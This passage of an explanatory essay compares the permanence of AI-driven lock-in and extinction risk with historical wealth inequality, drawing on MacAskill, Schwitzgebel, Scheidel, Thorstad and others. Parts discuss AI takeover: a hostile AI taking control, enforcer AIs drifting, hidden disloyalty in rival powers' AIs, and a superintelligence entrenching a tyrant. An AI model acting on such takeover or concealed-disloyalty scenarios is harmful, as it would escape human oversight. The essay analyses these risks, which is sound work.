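A written constitution can survive for centuries, but the people who interpret it change. An AI's goals depend on its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a computer can copy exactly. Suppose a government keeps ten copies in different places, each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any given year, and the government replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion, so total loss would be unlikely even over a billion years. But a computer virus that reached every data centre, or an order from a new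 president, could destroy all ten at once.

Storage also preserves only what is already there. If nobody can reliably align an AI, nobody can use one to preserve a constitution. A hostile AI that took over would face a similar problem, since it would need its successors to share its goals.

The next requirement is an enforcer. In the Forethought essay, a dominant power trains an AI whose goal is to uphold a constitution, makes every military and police robot obey that constitution, and watches for attempts to build disloyal robots. The enforcing AIs will change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original to check them. But even a perfectly preserved original would meet cases it had not anticipated. Its rulings on them would be new law, and two copies with different experiences might rule differently. The method could therefore preserve a ban on rival armies much more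 reliably than a subtle idea such as liberty.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might have turned on each other, as Stalin turned on his colleagues. A dictator could avoid this problem by designing subjects who want to obey. Such a regime would need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. MacAskill accepts that a dictator who lives forever could still change his views, but people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that no evidence can shake a belief they want to keep.

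The remaining threat to a permanent outcome is rival powers. A single world power would have none. Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. In the past, such periods have ended when attackers found ways to overcome castles or trenches. A future one might not end if technology reached a point where nothing important remained to be invented, or if each power held distant star systems that were easy to defend. The original division of territory could then last as long as the stars. If the stars went to the highest bidders, the wealth of whoever was rich at the time could last that long too.

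Nobody would need all these tools at the start. A government that can secure its power for ten years could use that time to find ways of securing it for another twenty, and then forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. People with good intentions could do this too, because someone who fears a future fascist government has a reason to make liberal democracy impossible to abolish. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses forever could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

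### Competition, drift and the historical record

These mechanisms work best for a single winner, and there may not be one. Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that even fast AI growth would probably be spread over many systems, like an economy of machines growing together, and that space settlements would become more varied as they lost contact with one another.

Competition could also erode values. Suppose two powers have similar AIs, and one power delays each upgrade to check that the new model is loyal to its constitution. If the other skips the checks, it may grow faster and eventually dominate. After enough rounds, the surviving systems would be those good at growing, whatever their founders had wanted. The two powers could avoid this race with a treaty that their AIs enforce, but each would need to inspect the other's AIs well enough to detect hidden disloyalty.

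However, drift among AIs would not necessarily return control to people. Human governments have risen and fallen for thousands of years without gorillas regaining any control over their forests. Humanity's loss of control would be permanent even if no particular AI or set of values lasted, as long as whatever came next was also not human.

Where people do remain in charge, there is good historical reason to doubt that an order will last. MacAskill lists rulers who tried to entrench their values, and most of them failed. Mary I burned Protestants to restore Catholicism in England, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years. Pol Pot was still urging his party to purify itself in 1978, and Vietnam drove him from power in January 1979. The clearest success on the list was in destroying a Christian sect, the Cathars. Pope Innocent III's crusade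 against them helped to eliminate Catharism from Europe by 1350, and it never recovered.

These failures are more consistent with the argument for lock-in than they first appear. Mary died and her successor disagreed with her, while foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot. Immortal rulers and a world without rivals would eliminate those causes of change. But the causes of a collapse are easier to identify afterwards than in advance. A planner in 1550 would have missed many of the things that later brought down monarchies, and a planner today may also be missing some of what could bring down a future regime.

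Evidence of very long-lasting effects is also thin. Thorstad finds few established examples, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, and some of those have other explanations. The US Constitution is a partial example, since its liberal values have survived in modified form for more than two centuries, which is a long time for a constitution but far short of permanent.

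### Do all effects wash out?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters mainly for its effect on the rest of her life. The comparison works only if today's choices have lasting effects that people can foresee. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives three arguments that no one can be justified in expecting an action available now to do non-negligible good a billion years from now.

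One objection is that if the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects, whose sum is undefined. Even a 0.1% chance of such a universe makes the expected total undefined. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up all the consequences of an action. But as Schwitzgebel's own example shows, it would also mean we could not rank giving a million dollars to charity above burning down a neighbour's house. The objection therefore gives no special reason to doubt that AI's effects would last.

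Another argument is that nobody knows which actions would make the distant future better. Schwitzgebel imagines that a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise frighten the survivors into being more careful. If this cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%, and starting a nuclear war would look like a good idea. He doesn't believe it is. He made up the story to show that the usual ones about helping the distant future may be no better founded. If he is right, we can't be confident whether a lasting effect would be good or bad, but the effect could still last.

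The remaining argument is that an action can make a difference in a billion years only if a chain of later events holds for ten million centuries. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it survives is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel also tries a much more generous assumption, a 1% chance of breaking every million years. Even then, only 0.004% of chains would last a billion years.

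The result depends on the risk staying constant, which believers in lock-in deny. If the chance of breaking were 50% in the first century, 25% in the second and kept halving, about 29% of chains would never break. Escape velocity is the claim that the risk could fall in something like this way. Nobody has shown that it would, and Schwitzgebel adds that a system rigid enough to preserve today's values might be bad at handling unforeseen dangers. He also relied on a steady risk in an earlier objection, that humanity cannot survive a million years with a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction every century. Philosophy, et cetera's *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and rejects that objection.

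A billion years is also a very demanding test. An order with a 1% chance of ending every million years would last about 100 million years on average, roughly 300 times as long as our species has existed. It would fail Schwitzgebel's test, but the people living under it would have good reason to call it permanent. He thinks AI risk is worth taking seriously for its possible effects on our grandchildren and, much more conjecturally, on people six hundred years from now.

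### Is this the most important time in history?

If AI is about to determine the entire future, the most important time in history is now or very soon. The philosopher Derek Parfit called our time the "hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that we probably don't live at such a time, and that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence is therefore probably wrong.

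He measures people's influence by the expected good they could do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. He then asks how likely it is, before looking at any evidence about our time, that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. To estimate this, he treats us as if we were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, there may be a trillion trillion people still to come, which makes the chance one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

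Very strong evidence can overcome long odds. To raise a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence must be about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that this ratio is only about three for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. The arguments about superintelligence are informal and concern events that haven't happened, so he doubts that they could provide a ratio of ten million.

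He also finds the conclusion "fishy". People who conclude that they live at history's most important moment should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Li Si, who served the state of Qin, told its ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", but the dynasty they founded lasted about fifteen years.

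Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit thought our time was critical because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and spread to the stars. When the size of the future population is uncertain, the right starting probability is the average of one divided by the population, which can be far higher than one divided by the average population.

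Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a million people will ever live. The chance of being the most influential person is about one in twenty, because half the time there are only ten people. Using the average population of about 500,000 would wrongly give a chance of one in 500,000. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. That is more than thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's lowest figure.

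Mogensen is right about the averages, but his correction supports some versions of the claim about AI more than others. Nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out and the people alive now are the most influential remaining because nobody comes after them. If humanity survives and trillions of trillions of people follow, the starting odds that our generation decides how they all live are still tiny. Someone who predicts permanent rule over a vast future therefore needs much stronger evidence than someone who fears extinction.

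We already have some of that evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, we are among roughly the first hundred billion, so something with odds of about one in ten trillion would already have happened. MacAskill agrees that living early, on a single planet, should greatly raise our estimate of our own influence. He thinks the best argument for raising it is fast economic growth. If the economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach ten billion billion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so the period of growth at today's rate must be brief. But he thinks these facts are evidence that the next few thousand years are unusually influential, not our own lifetimes in particular.

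He expects later people to be more influential because they will know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to human survival, and would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it trying to improve the distant future. By the same reasoning, we should leave our money to our descendants, especially since money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. Mogensen objects that the line between spending and investing is unclear. For example, spreading a religion in 1600 seems to count as spending, while recruiting altruists counts as investing. An AI catastrophe would also prevent our descendants from acting, and the advice to wait assumes they will be able to.

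MacAskill's measure of influence also depends on whether people know how to improve the future, which the claim about AI does not require. He gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. She was not influential in his sense, even though her time was pivotal. Likewise, the arrival of superintelligence could settle the future even if nobody knew how to improve the outcome. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that money spent on AI now does the most good than against the idea that AI could settle the future.

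By 2025, MacAskill estimated that events this century would remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread. He expected most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control, such as who holds power and who gets to settle space. About two thirds of the variance would remain for later centuries to resolve.

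## How large and how lasting a problem is wealth inequality?

Archaeologists have traced something like wealth inequality back about ten thousand years. This long record makes inequality far easier to study than a superintelligence, but scholars still disagree about how much harm inequality does and whether peaceful societies can reduce it.

### How unequal the world is

The poorest half of the world's adults, about 2.8 billion people, own 2% of all wealth. The richest 10% own three quarters of it and the richest 1% own 37%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. Fewer than 60,000 people at the very top own about three times as much as the poorest half combined. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts this top group's average wealth at almost €1 billion per person,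 compared with about €6,500 for the poorest half. Income is less concentrated than wealth, but the richest 10% still receive 53% of it and the poorest half 8%.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. It equals half the average gap in wealth between two people picked at random, divided by average wealth. *Thermodynamic description of wealth inequality in the world* (2026) lists wealth Ginis of 0.84 for the world in 2021, 0.85 for the United States in 2019 and 0.75 for Germany in 2010.

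If Germany were a village of 100 people who owned 1,000 gold coins, the average would be ten coins each. The poorest fifty would have 32 coins between them, less than one each. The next forty would have about nine and a half each. The richest ten would have 590, and one of those ten would have 183. Two villagers picked at random would differ by 15 coins on average. Dividing that gap by the average of ten coins and halving the result gives the Gini coefficient, 0.75. A quite different village, in which 25 people had forty coins each and the other 75 had nothing, would have the same Gini coefficient.

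Whether wealth inequality is growing depends on the region and on which groups one compares. Over the past three decades, the wealth of the poorest half grew by about 3.4% a year and that of the richest tenth by 2.9%, so the poorest half gained slightly on the richest tenth. Billionaires' wealth grew by 8% a year. Over thirty years, these rates multiply the wealth of the poorest half by 2.7, that of the richest tenth by 2.4 and that of billionaires by 10. Disslbacher, Morelli and Targa find sharp increases in inequality in Latin America, North America, India and China, and more stable levels in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They also find that estimates vary a good deal between data sources, so a difference of a few hundredths between two countries' Gini coefficients may reflect the sources used rather than a real difference in inequality.

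### Ten thousand years of houses

For most of the past ten thousand years nobody recorded what people owned, so archaeologists use the sizes of their houses to estimate inequality. In 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published studies that draw on a database of about 47,000 houses at more than 1,100 sites. House size probably understates wealth inequality, since someone with a thousand times her neighbour's wealth doesn't live in a house a thousand times as large.

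In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) found that lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops. In the smallest independent settlements, the Gini for house size was a little below 0.25 whether or not people farmed. The Gini rose mainly in the towns and cities at the top of larger networks of settlements, and where good land had become scarcer than labour. Unlike physical strength, scarce land is something families can pass down for generations.

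Large states did not have to be very unequal, though. *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025) counted the levels in each state's settlement hierarchy, from one for a lone village to six for Roman England. At sites with at least fifty measured houses, this number explained 27% of the variation in inequality. Adding a score for how autocratic the government was raised the figure to 42%. Athens and Mohenjo-daro, for example, both headed large hierarchies, but they shared power fairly widely and had low Ginis. Some of this pattern may be circular, because the experts judged autocracy partly by architecture, and a huge palace also raises the Gini.

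### What has brought inequality down?

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2017) argues that only four kinds of disaster have ever reduced inequality on a large scale: wars that mobilise whole societies, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues.

These disasters reduced inequality in different ways. Plagues killed workers but left the land intact, so labour became scarce, wages rose and rents fell. When a state collapsed, almost everybody suffered, but the rich had the most to lose because their fortunes depended on positions and protection that no longer existed. Communists seized property and redistributed or collectivised it. The world wars ruined the rich through destruction, inflation and confiscatory taxes, and also helped bring about stronger unions, wider voting rights and larger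 welfare states. Hundreds of millions of people died in these disasters, so even the people who most want equality would be unlikely to choose them as a way to achieve it.

The archaeology supports Scheidel only in part. Feinman and colleagues found that houses became more equal in size after the end of Roman England around 410, but less equal after the decline of Teotihuacan in central Mexico around 600. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (McCoy, Birch and colleagues, 2025) compared fortified settlements with unfortified ones. Between ten and six thousand years ago, the fortified settlements were about as unequal as the others or slightly less so. In Southwest Asia they later became more unequal than the others, around the time people there began to build inner walls. McCoy and colleagues think these walls protected the rich from their neighbours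 as well as from invaders.

However, Scheidel himself says that most wars had no consistent effect on inequality. In his view, war reduces inequality only when it involves the whole of society, which few states before the twentieth century could manage. The evidence from ancient fortifications therefore counts against the general claim that war reduces inequality, but not much against his narrower claim.

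The fall in inequality during the twentieth century is a better test. About a century ago, the richest 1% owned 50% to 70% of private wealth in the Western countries with good records. Their share fell sharply from the 1920s to the 1970s. Since then it has stayed low in Europe and risen in the United States.

Scheidel attributes the fall to the world wars and their long aftermath, while the economist Daniel Waldenström attributes it largely to growth in ordinary people's homes and pensions. Around 1900, most wealth consisted of farm estates and companies, which belonged mainly to the rich. Most of the wealth added after the Second World War was in houses and pension savings, held mainly by everyone else. The share of the rich could therefore shrink without anyone destroying or confiscating their property.

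Sweden fought in neither world war, and its wealth became much more equal too. Scheidel answers that the wars and the fear of communism also changed politics in countries that stayed out of the fighting. This may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because the wars affected nearly every country in some way. His explanation also overlaps with Waldenström's. Waldenström suggests that democracy, wider education and better labour rights raised workers' earnings and so let them save, and Scheidel thinks war helped bring about wider voting rights and stronger unions.

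### Can people reverse it?

Wealth inequality has risen and fallen many times, so it isn't permanent in the way that extinction is. But the reductions have often been temporary. As Europe's population recovered from the Black Death, labour became plentiful again and workers lost much of what they had gained. Scheidel thinks the equalizing effects of the world wars are also fading as top tax rates and union membership fall.

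Europe since the 1970s is the best evidence against the view that equality always fades. The richest 1%'s share of wealth there has stayed near its historic low for about half a century, or perhaps risen slightly, while total private wealth has grown much faster than income. If Waldenström is right, a society where most families own a home and have a pension can stay fairly equal without another war.

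Governments also reduce income inequality every year through taxes and transfers, which cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary*. The effect lasts only as long as the policies do. It is weakest at the top, where billionaires pay a smaller share of their income in tax than most households with far lower incomes. A historical survey by Jesper Roine and Waldenström links democracy and high marginal tax rates to lower shares for the rich. This is a correlation, though, and it may be easier to tax the rich where they are already weak.

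Peaceful reductions in inequality have generally been small. Scheidel's most promising example is the fall in income inequality in Latin America in the early 2000s, but he calls it modest and doubts it will last. In the data behind *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class* (2025), the average income Gini of 215 countries rose from 0.508 in 1980 to 0.521 in 2007, then fell to just under 0.5 by 2023. By comparison, the wealth share of the richest 1% fell by more than half in several countries during the twentieth century.

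People can make a society much more equal, but nobody has a peaceful way to do so reliably on a large scale. Scheidel thinks it might be "nearly impossible" to reverse the trend towards greater concentration, though he says in Stanford News' *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* that "history does not determine the future". Even on his pessimistic view, inequality has not become permanent. Each generation has had another chance to reduce it, and future generations would lose that chance only if something new, such as machines that do all the work, took away the bargaining power of everyone who isn't rich.

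### What an extra dollar is worth

One of the oldest arguments for sharing wealth more equally is that a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, because the more money someone has, the less an extra dollar improves their life. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared people's incomes with how well they said their lives were going. Well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. This held in rich and poor countries, and for rich and poor people within a country. They found no income above which well-being stopped rising.

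If we assume, as a rough figure, that doubling someone's income raises their life satisfaction by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, then a person whose income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 a year gains 0.3 points. If the extra $1,000 comes from someone who earns $100,000 a year, that person loses about 0.004 points. The money does roughly 70 times as much good for the recipient as it did for the person who gave it up.

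The same figure can be used to estimate roughly how much life satisfaction the world loses through unequal incomes. People in the poorest half have, on average, 16% of the world's mean income, those in the richest tenth have 5.3 times the mean, and those in between have close to the mean. If the same total income were shared equally, mean life satisfaction would rise by about 0.33 points, slightly more than if everyone's income doubled. In reality, total income would fall, because people would have much less reason to work. The calculation also assumes that higher income causes higher life satisfaction.

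Nearly all of the gain would go to people who are now poor. They would gain just as much if growth raised their incomes and the rich kept all their money. Diminishing marginal utility is therefore a strong reason to give money to the poor, but it doesn't show that the gap between rich and poor hurts anyone.

According to the World Inequality Lab, the poorest half of the world's people received about 14% of the world's income in 1820 and receive 8% now. They are worse off relative to everyone else, but because average income has risen about sixteenfold since 1800, their own income has grown roughly ninefold.

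### Does the gap itself kill people?

Many researchers think that living in an unequal society is bad for people's health even if they aren't poor. Naoki Kondo and colleagues made the best-known estimate in a 2009 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies that took account of each person's own income or social position. *Going upstream*, a review of such reviews, reports that they found mortality 8% higher for each unit of inequality (95% confidence interval 6% to 10%). The unit in the original paper is a rise of 0.05 in the income Gini.

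Kondo and colleagues calculated that, if inequality causes these deaths, bringing the Gini below 0.3 in 30 mostly rich countries would prevent about 1.5 million of them, or 9.6% of deaths between the ages of 15 and 60. The 1.5 million can't be a yearly toll, though people sometimes quote it as one. If 1.5 million is 9.6% of the deaths, the total is about 16 million, far more than the number of people of those ages who die in those countries in a year. The yearly total is probably between one and two million, and 9.6% of that is between 100,000 and 200,000.

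In a later summary in *Socioeconomic Disparities and Health*, Kondo (2012) added that the harm may begin only above a certain level of inequality and may take years to appear. Either would make a real effect easy to miss, but testing different thresholds and delays also gives researchers more ways to find a pattern by chance.

The main objection dates from 1998, when the economist Hugh Gravelle called the link between inequality and a population's health a "statistical artefact", as *Income inequality and self-rated health status in Colombia* recounts. Suppose a person's annual risk of dying is 2% on an income of $10,000, 1.2% on $30,000 and 1% on $50,000. In a town where everyone earns $30,000, 1.2% of people die each year. In a town where half earn $10,000 and half earn $50,000, average income is the same but 1.5% die. The unequal town's death rate is 25% higher because half its people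 are poor, even though nobody's health depends on what their neighbours earn.

Studies that adjust for each person's own income are meant to solve this problem, but their results conflict. Several large American studies found no effect of inequality for most people. *Going upstream* rated the quality of eight of the nine income inequality reviews it included as critically low and the other as low.

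The newest large meta-analysis, *Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self‐Rated Health and All‐Cause Mortality* (Shimonovich, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), found mortality only about 2% higher for each rise of 0.05 in the Gini, compared with Kondo's 8%. It also found the evidence too weak to show that inequality was the cause. At 2%, the yearly toll in Kondo's 30 countries would fall to roughly 25,000 to 50,000 deaths, and the true figure could be zero. So a confident claim that inequality kills millions of people a year in rich countries goes well beyond the evidence, though there is much stronger evidence for claims about poverty.

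### Status and political influence

If inequality does harm health directly, one likely reason is that people compare their status with that of others, and those who feel they rank low may suffer stress and shame that make them ill. Kondo's studies of older people in Japan support this. Economic growth can't solve such a problem, because not everyone can be above average.

But if status mattered a great deal, people in more equal societies should on average be noticeably happier, and the evidence for that is poor. One of the reviews in *Going upstream* found almost no correlation (−0.01) between income inequality and well-being. Perhaps people mostly compare themselves with friends and colleagues rather than billionaires. Some may also see other people's success as a sign that they could succeed too, in which case the average would hide the harm to everyone else.

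Political influence is a stronger reason to worry about the gap itself. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth of citizens give most of the political donations, according to the World Inequality Lab. Politics is a contest, so how much someone can spend compared with everyone else matters. A teacher who can afford to give ten times as much as a teacher could two generations ago has no more influence if billionaires can also give ten times as much as they could then.

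Donations don't always buy results, and parties that outspend their rivals sometimes lose. The Lab says voters have not redistributed more partly because poorer people no longer vote together. Education and income now pull voters towards different parties, and cities and small towns have grown further apart politically. Still, the rich may be able to protect their wealth by keeping a few tax rules off the agenda, even if they lose some elections.

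If everyone's wealth and income grew tenfold overnight, with enough goods to match, the harms of poverty, such as hunger and untreated illness, would shrink or disappear. So would most of the gain from an equal world in the earlier calculation. The gap in political influence and the harm from low status, however large it is, would remain because they come from inequality itself. Someone who cares mainly about hunger and illness should want to end poverty, with or without a smaller gap. Political influence and status are reasons to care how much the rich have, even in a society where nobody is poor.

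Some of this damage is permanent, even though a society can recover from inequality. A woman who died of poverty in an unequal country in 1910 could not benefit from that country's greater equality in 1970. Such deaths add up for as long as the problem lasts. At 100,000 a year, they would total ten million over a century.

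## How do the two compare if future generations count?

If only the deaths count, a war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people. Parfit thought it would be many times worse. After the smaller war, the survivors could rebuild over some centuries, but after the larger one there would never again be people, music or science. Some of Parfit's followers have concluded that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than tackling poverty or inequality. Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

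### The argument from the size of the future

The conclusion depends on how many people could still live. One of Bostrom's cautious estimates assumes a constant population of a billion on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes ten million billion (10<sup>16</sup>) lives. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected hundred million lives.

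In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider six scenarios for how many people will live in the future. In the smallest, ten billion people live in each century for a million years, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> lives. In the largest, digital people fill the Milky Way, which gives 10<sup>45</sup>. The large scenarios can dominate the expected number of lives even if they are unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, while a 50% chance that humanity has no future only halves the expected total.

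According to the Global Priorities Institute, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. They also estimate that spending $250 billion on preventing pandemics would cut the risk of human extinction in the next century by one in 2.2 million. These figures imply that each $100 would save about 200 million expected lives, whereas $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, a view they call strong longtermism.

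This gap comes almost entirely from the number of future lives. With 10<sup>14</sup> lives instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, the same pandemic spending would save about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than bed nets. Spending on AI alignment might do better. In the institute's example, $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would save 100 expected lives per $100 even in the smallest scenario. But the one-in-100,000 figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured what a billion dollars of alignment research achieves.

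Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to act on these sums when the benefits are much greater than those of any alternative, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and the action breaks no serious moral constraint. Whether claims of justice amount to such a constraint is a separate dispute.

Even if the argument works, it may not require a large share of the world's money. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that it concerns the next dollars spent on reducing risk and does not show how quickly the returns would fall. The best opportunities might run out once the world was spending, say, 2% of its GDP on them. That would be more than $2 trillion a year, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety, but it would leave 98% for everything else, including reducing inequality.

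### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a rule for comparing lasting effects. The value of bringing about a state of affairs is its significance times its persistence times its contingency. Significance is the average value of the state per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which that value depends on the action, given what would have happened otherwise.

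A wealth tax might do moderate good each year and last until a later parliament repeals it. Its contingency would be low if the country was going to adopt a similar tax within a decade anyway. Western Europe's low concentration of wealth has persisted for about half a century, but if Waldenström is right that it came largely from the spread of home ownership and pensions, no single reform was responsible for much of it.

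Human extinction has enormous significance because it removes all the value of human life, and it is permanent. Its contingency is less obvious. If something else would have wiped out humanity a century later, preventing extinction by AI gains humanity only that century.

### A model with numbers

Thorstad borrows a model from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. In this model, each century of human life is worth *v*, and humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century. Suppose someone finds a way to cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting the risk in later centuries.

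The action prevents extinction with probability *f* × *r*. When it does, humanity gains this century and any later ones it survives, which together are worth *v*/*r* on average. The action's expected value is therefore *f* × *v*, whatever *r* is. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity but shortens the future humanity gains, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

If *f* is 0.1, the action cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth and is worth 0.1*v*. A social reform that makes one century 5% better is worth 0.05*v*, so the action is only twice as good. A 5% improvement is a lot to expect of a reform. On the rough calculation based on Stevenson and Wolfers's findings, sharing all the world's income equally, without reducing production, would raise average life satisfaction by about a third of a point out of ten.

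The result is very different if the risk falls to a much lower level, *q*, after this century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last 1/*q* centuries instead of 1/*r*, so the action is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*q*. With *r* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.0001, the action is worth 200*v*, or 4,000 times the value of the reform.

MacAskill's rule gives the same results:

| Action | Significance (per century) | Persistence (centuries) | Contingency | Value |
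|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reform that lasts one century | 0.05*v* | 1 | 1 | 0.05*v* |
| Cutting risk from 20% to 18%, if the danger continues | *v* | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1*v* |
| Cutting risk from 20% to 18%, if lasting safety follows | *v* | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200*v* |
| A reform that lasts as long as humanity, if lasting safety follows | 0.05*v* | 8,000 | 1 | 400*v* |

The last row shows that, if lasting safety follows, a 5% improvement that endured for the rest of human history would be worth twice as much as the cut in risk. The gap therefore does not come from the subject of AI as such. (The 8,000 centuries allow for the 20% chance that humanity dies out this century.) Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a general way to make such comparisons. It treats the value of humanity over time as a curve, so the value of any change is the area between the old curve and the new one. Extinction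 drops the curve to zero, and a lasting reform raises it slightly for its whole length.

No known wealth reform has lasted for thousands of centuries, and later generations might well have made any given reform anyway. Greaves and Tarsney observe that extinction has an obvious lock-in mechanism, while most other ways of improving the far future depend on long, speculative causal chains. In this model, a reform could matter as much as preventing extinction only if something unusual made it permanent.

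### Would the danger end?

The factor of 4,000 depends on what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, an idea he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the present danger. To produce a factor that large, the risk must fall soon and by a very large amount.

*High risk, low reward* shows how quickly the value falls if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher. If the risk is 20% a century during the danger and 0.01% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160*v* when the danger lasts two centuries, 27*v* when it lasts ten, 3*v* when it lasts twenty and 0.1*v* when it lasts fifty. If the later risk is 1% a century, the same cut is worth 1.6*v* even when the danger lasts two centuries.

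Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and can expect a long, happy life afterwards, so she should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The other faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has left.

In these calculations, growth in the value of future centuries can partly make up for a lack of safety. If a century's value rises with the square of the number of centuries from now, the same cut in risk is worth 4.5*v* even if the risk stays at 20% forever. That is 90 times the value of the one-century reform, but far less than 4,000 times.

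Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk by as much as lasting safety requires. A world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as a country that already has 5% of the world's population. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as they spend more on cleaning up pollution. But his model assumes that consumption causes the risk, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Settling Mars could protect humanity from an asteroid, but the settlers probably could not stop a superintelligence that had already conquered Earth.

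In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, which is a large omission for a comparison between AI and inequality. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to him, distinguishes dangers that persist from the danger of a single transition. Nuclear war remains a risk for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. A benign superintelligence with a permanent lead over its rivals might then suppress the other risks too. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement.

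In the model, even a modest chance that the risk falls after this century makes reducing it now worth more than the reform. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01%, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20*v*, or 400 times as much as the reform. If the chance is 1%, the cut is worth 42 times as much as the reform, and if the chance is 0.1%, it is worth six times as much.

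This reply works only if people can align a superintelligence that can then eliminate nearly every other threat. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) says in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a defence of longtermism, that advanced AI has a non-trivial chance of doing this. A commenter objected that the extra assumptions make the case for reducing risk less attractive, particularly to people who don't believe in superintelligence. That objection holds for extinction risk in general, but it matters less for AI, because anyone who fears a takeover by superintelligence already thinks a machine could have that much power.

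But the largest values then come from aligning superintelligence rather than never building it. A ban might prevent an AI catastrophe while it lasted, but the risks of nuclear war and engineered viruses would remain, and every later century would have to enforce the ban. In the model, the ban's value stays close to 0.1*v* unless people use the delay to make a safe superintelligence possible or find lasting safety some other way. A superintelligence able to suppress every threat could also keep a tyrant in power, and the safe centuries might then be worth much less than *v*, or be worse than nothing.

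### Three disputed assumptions

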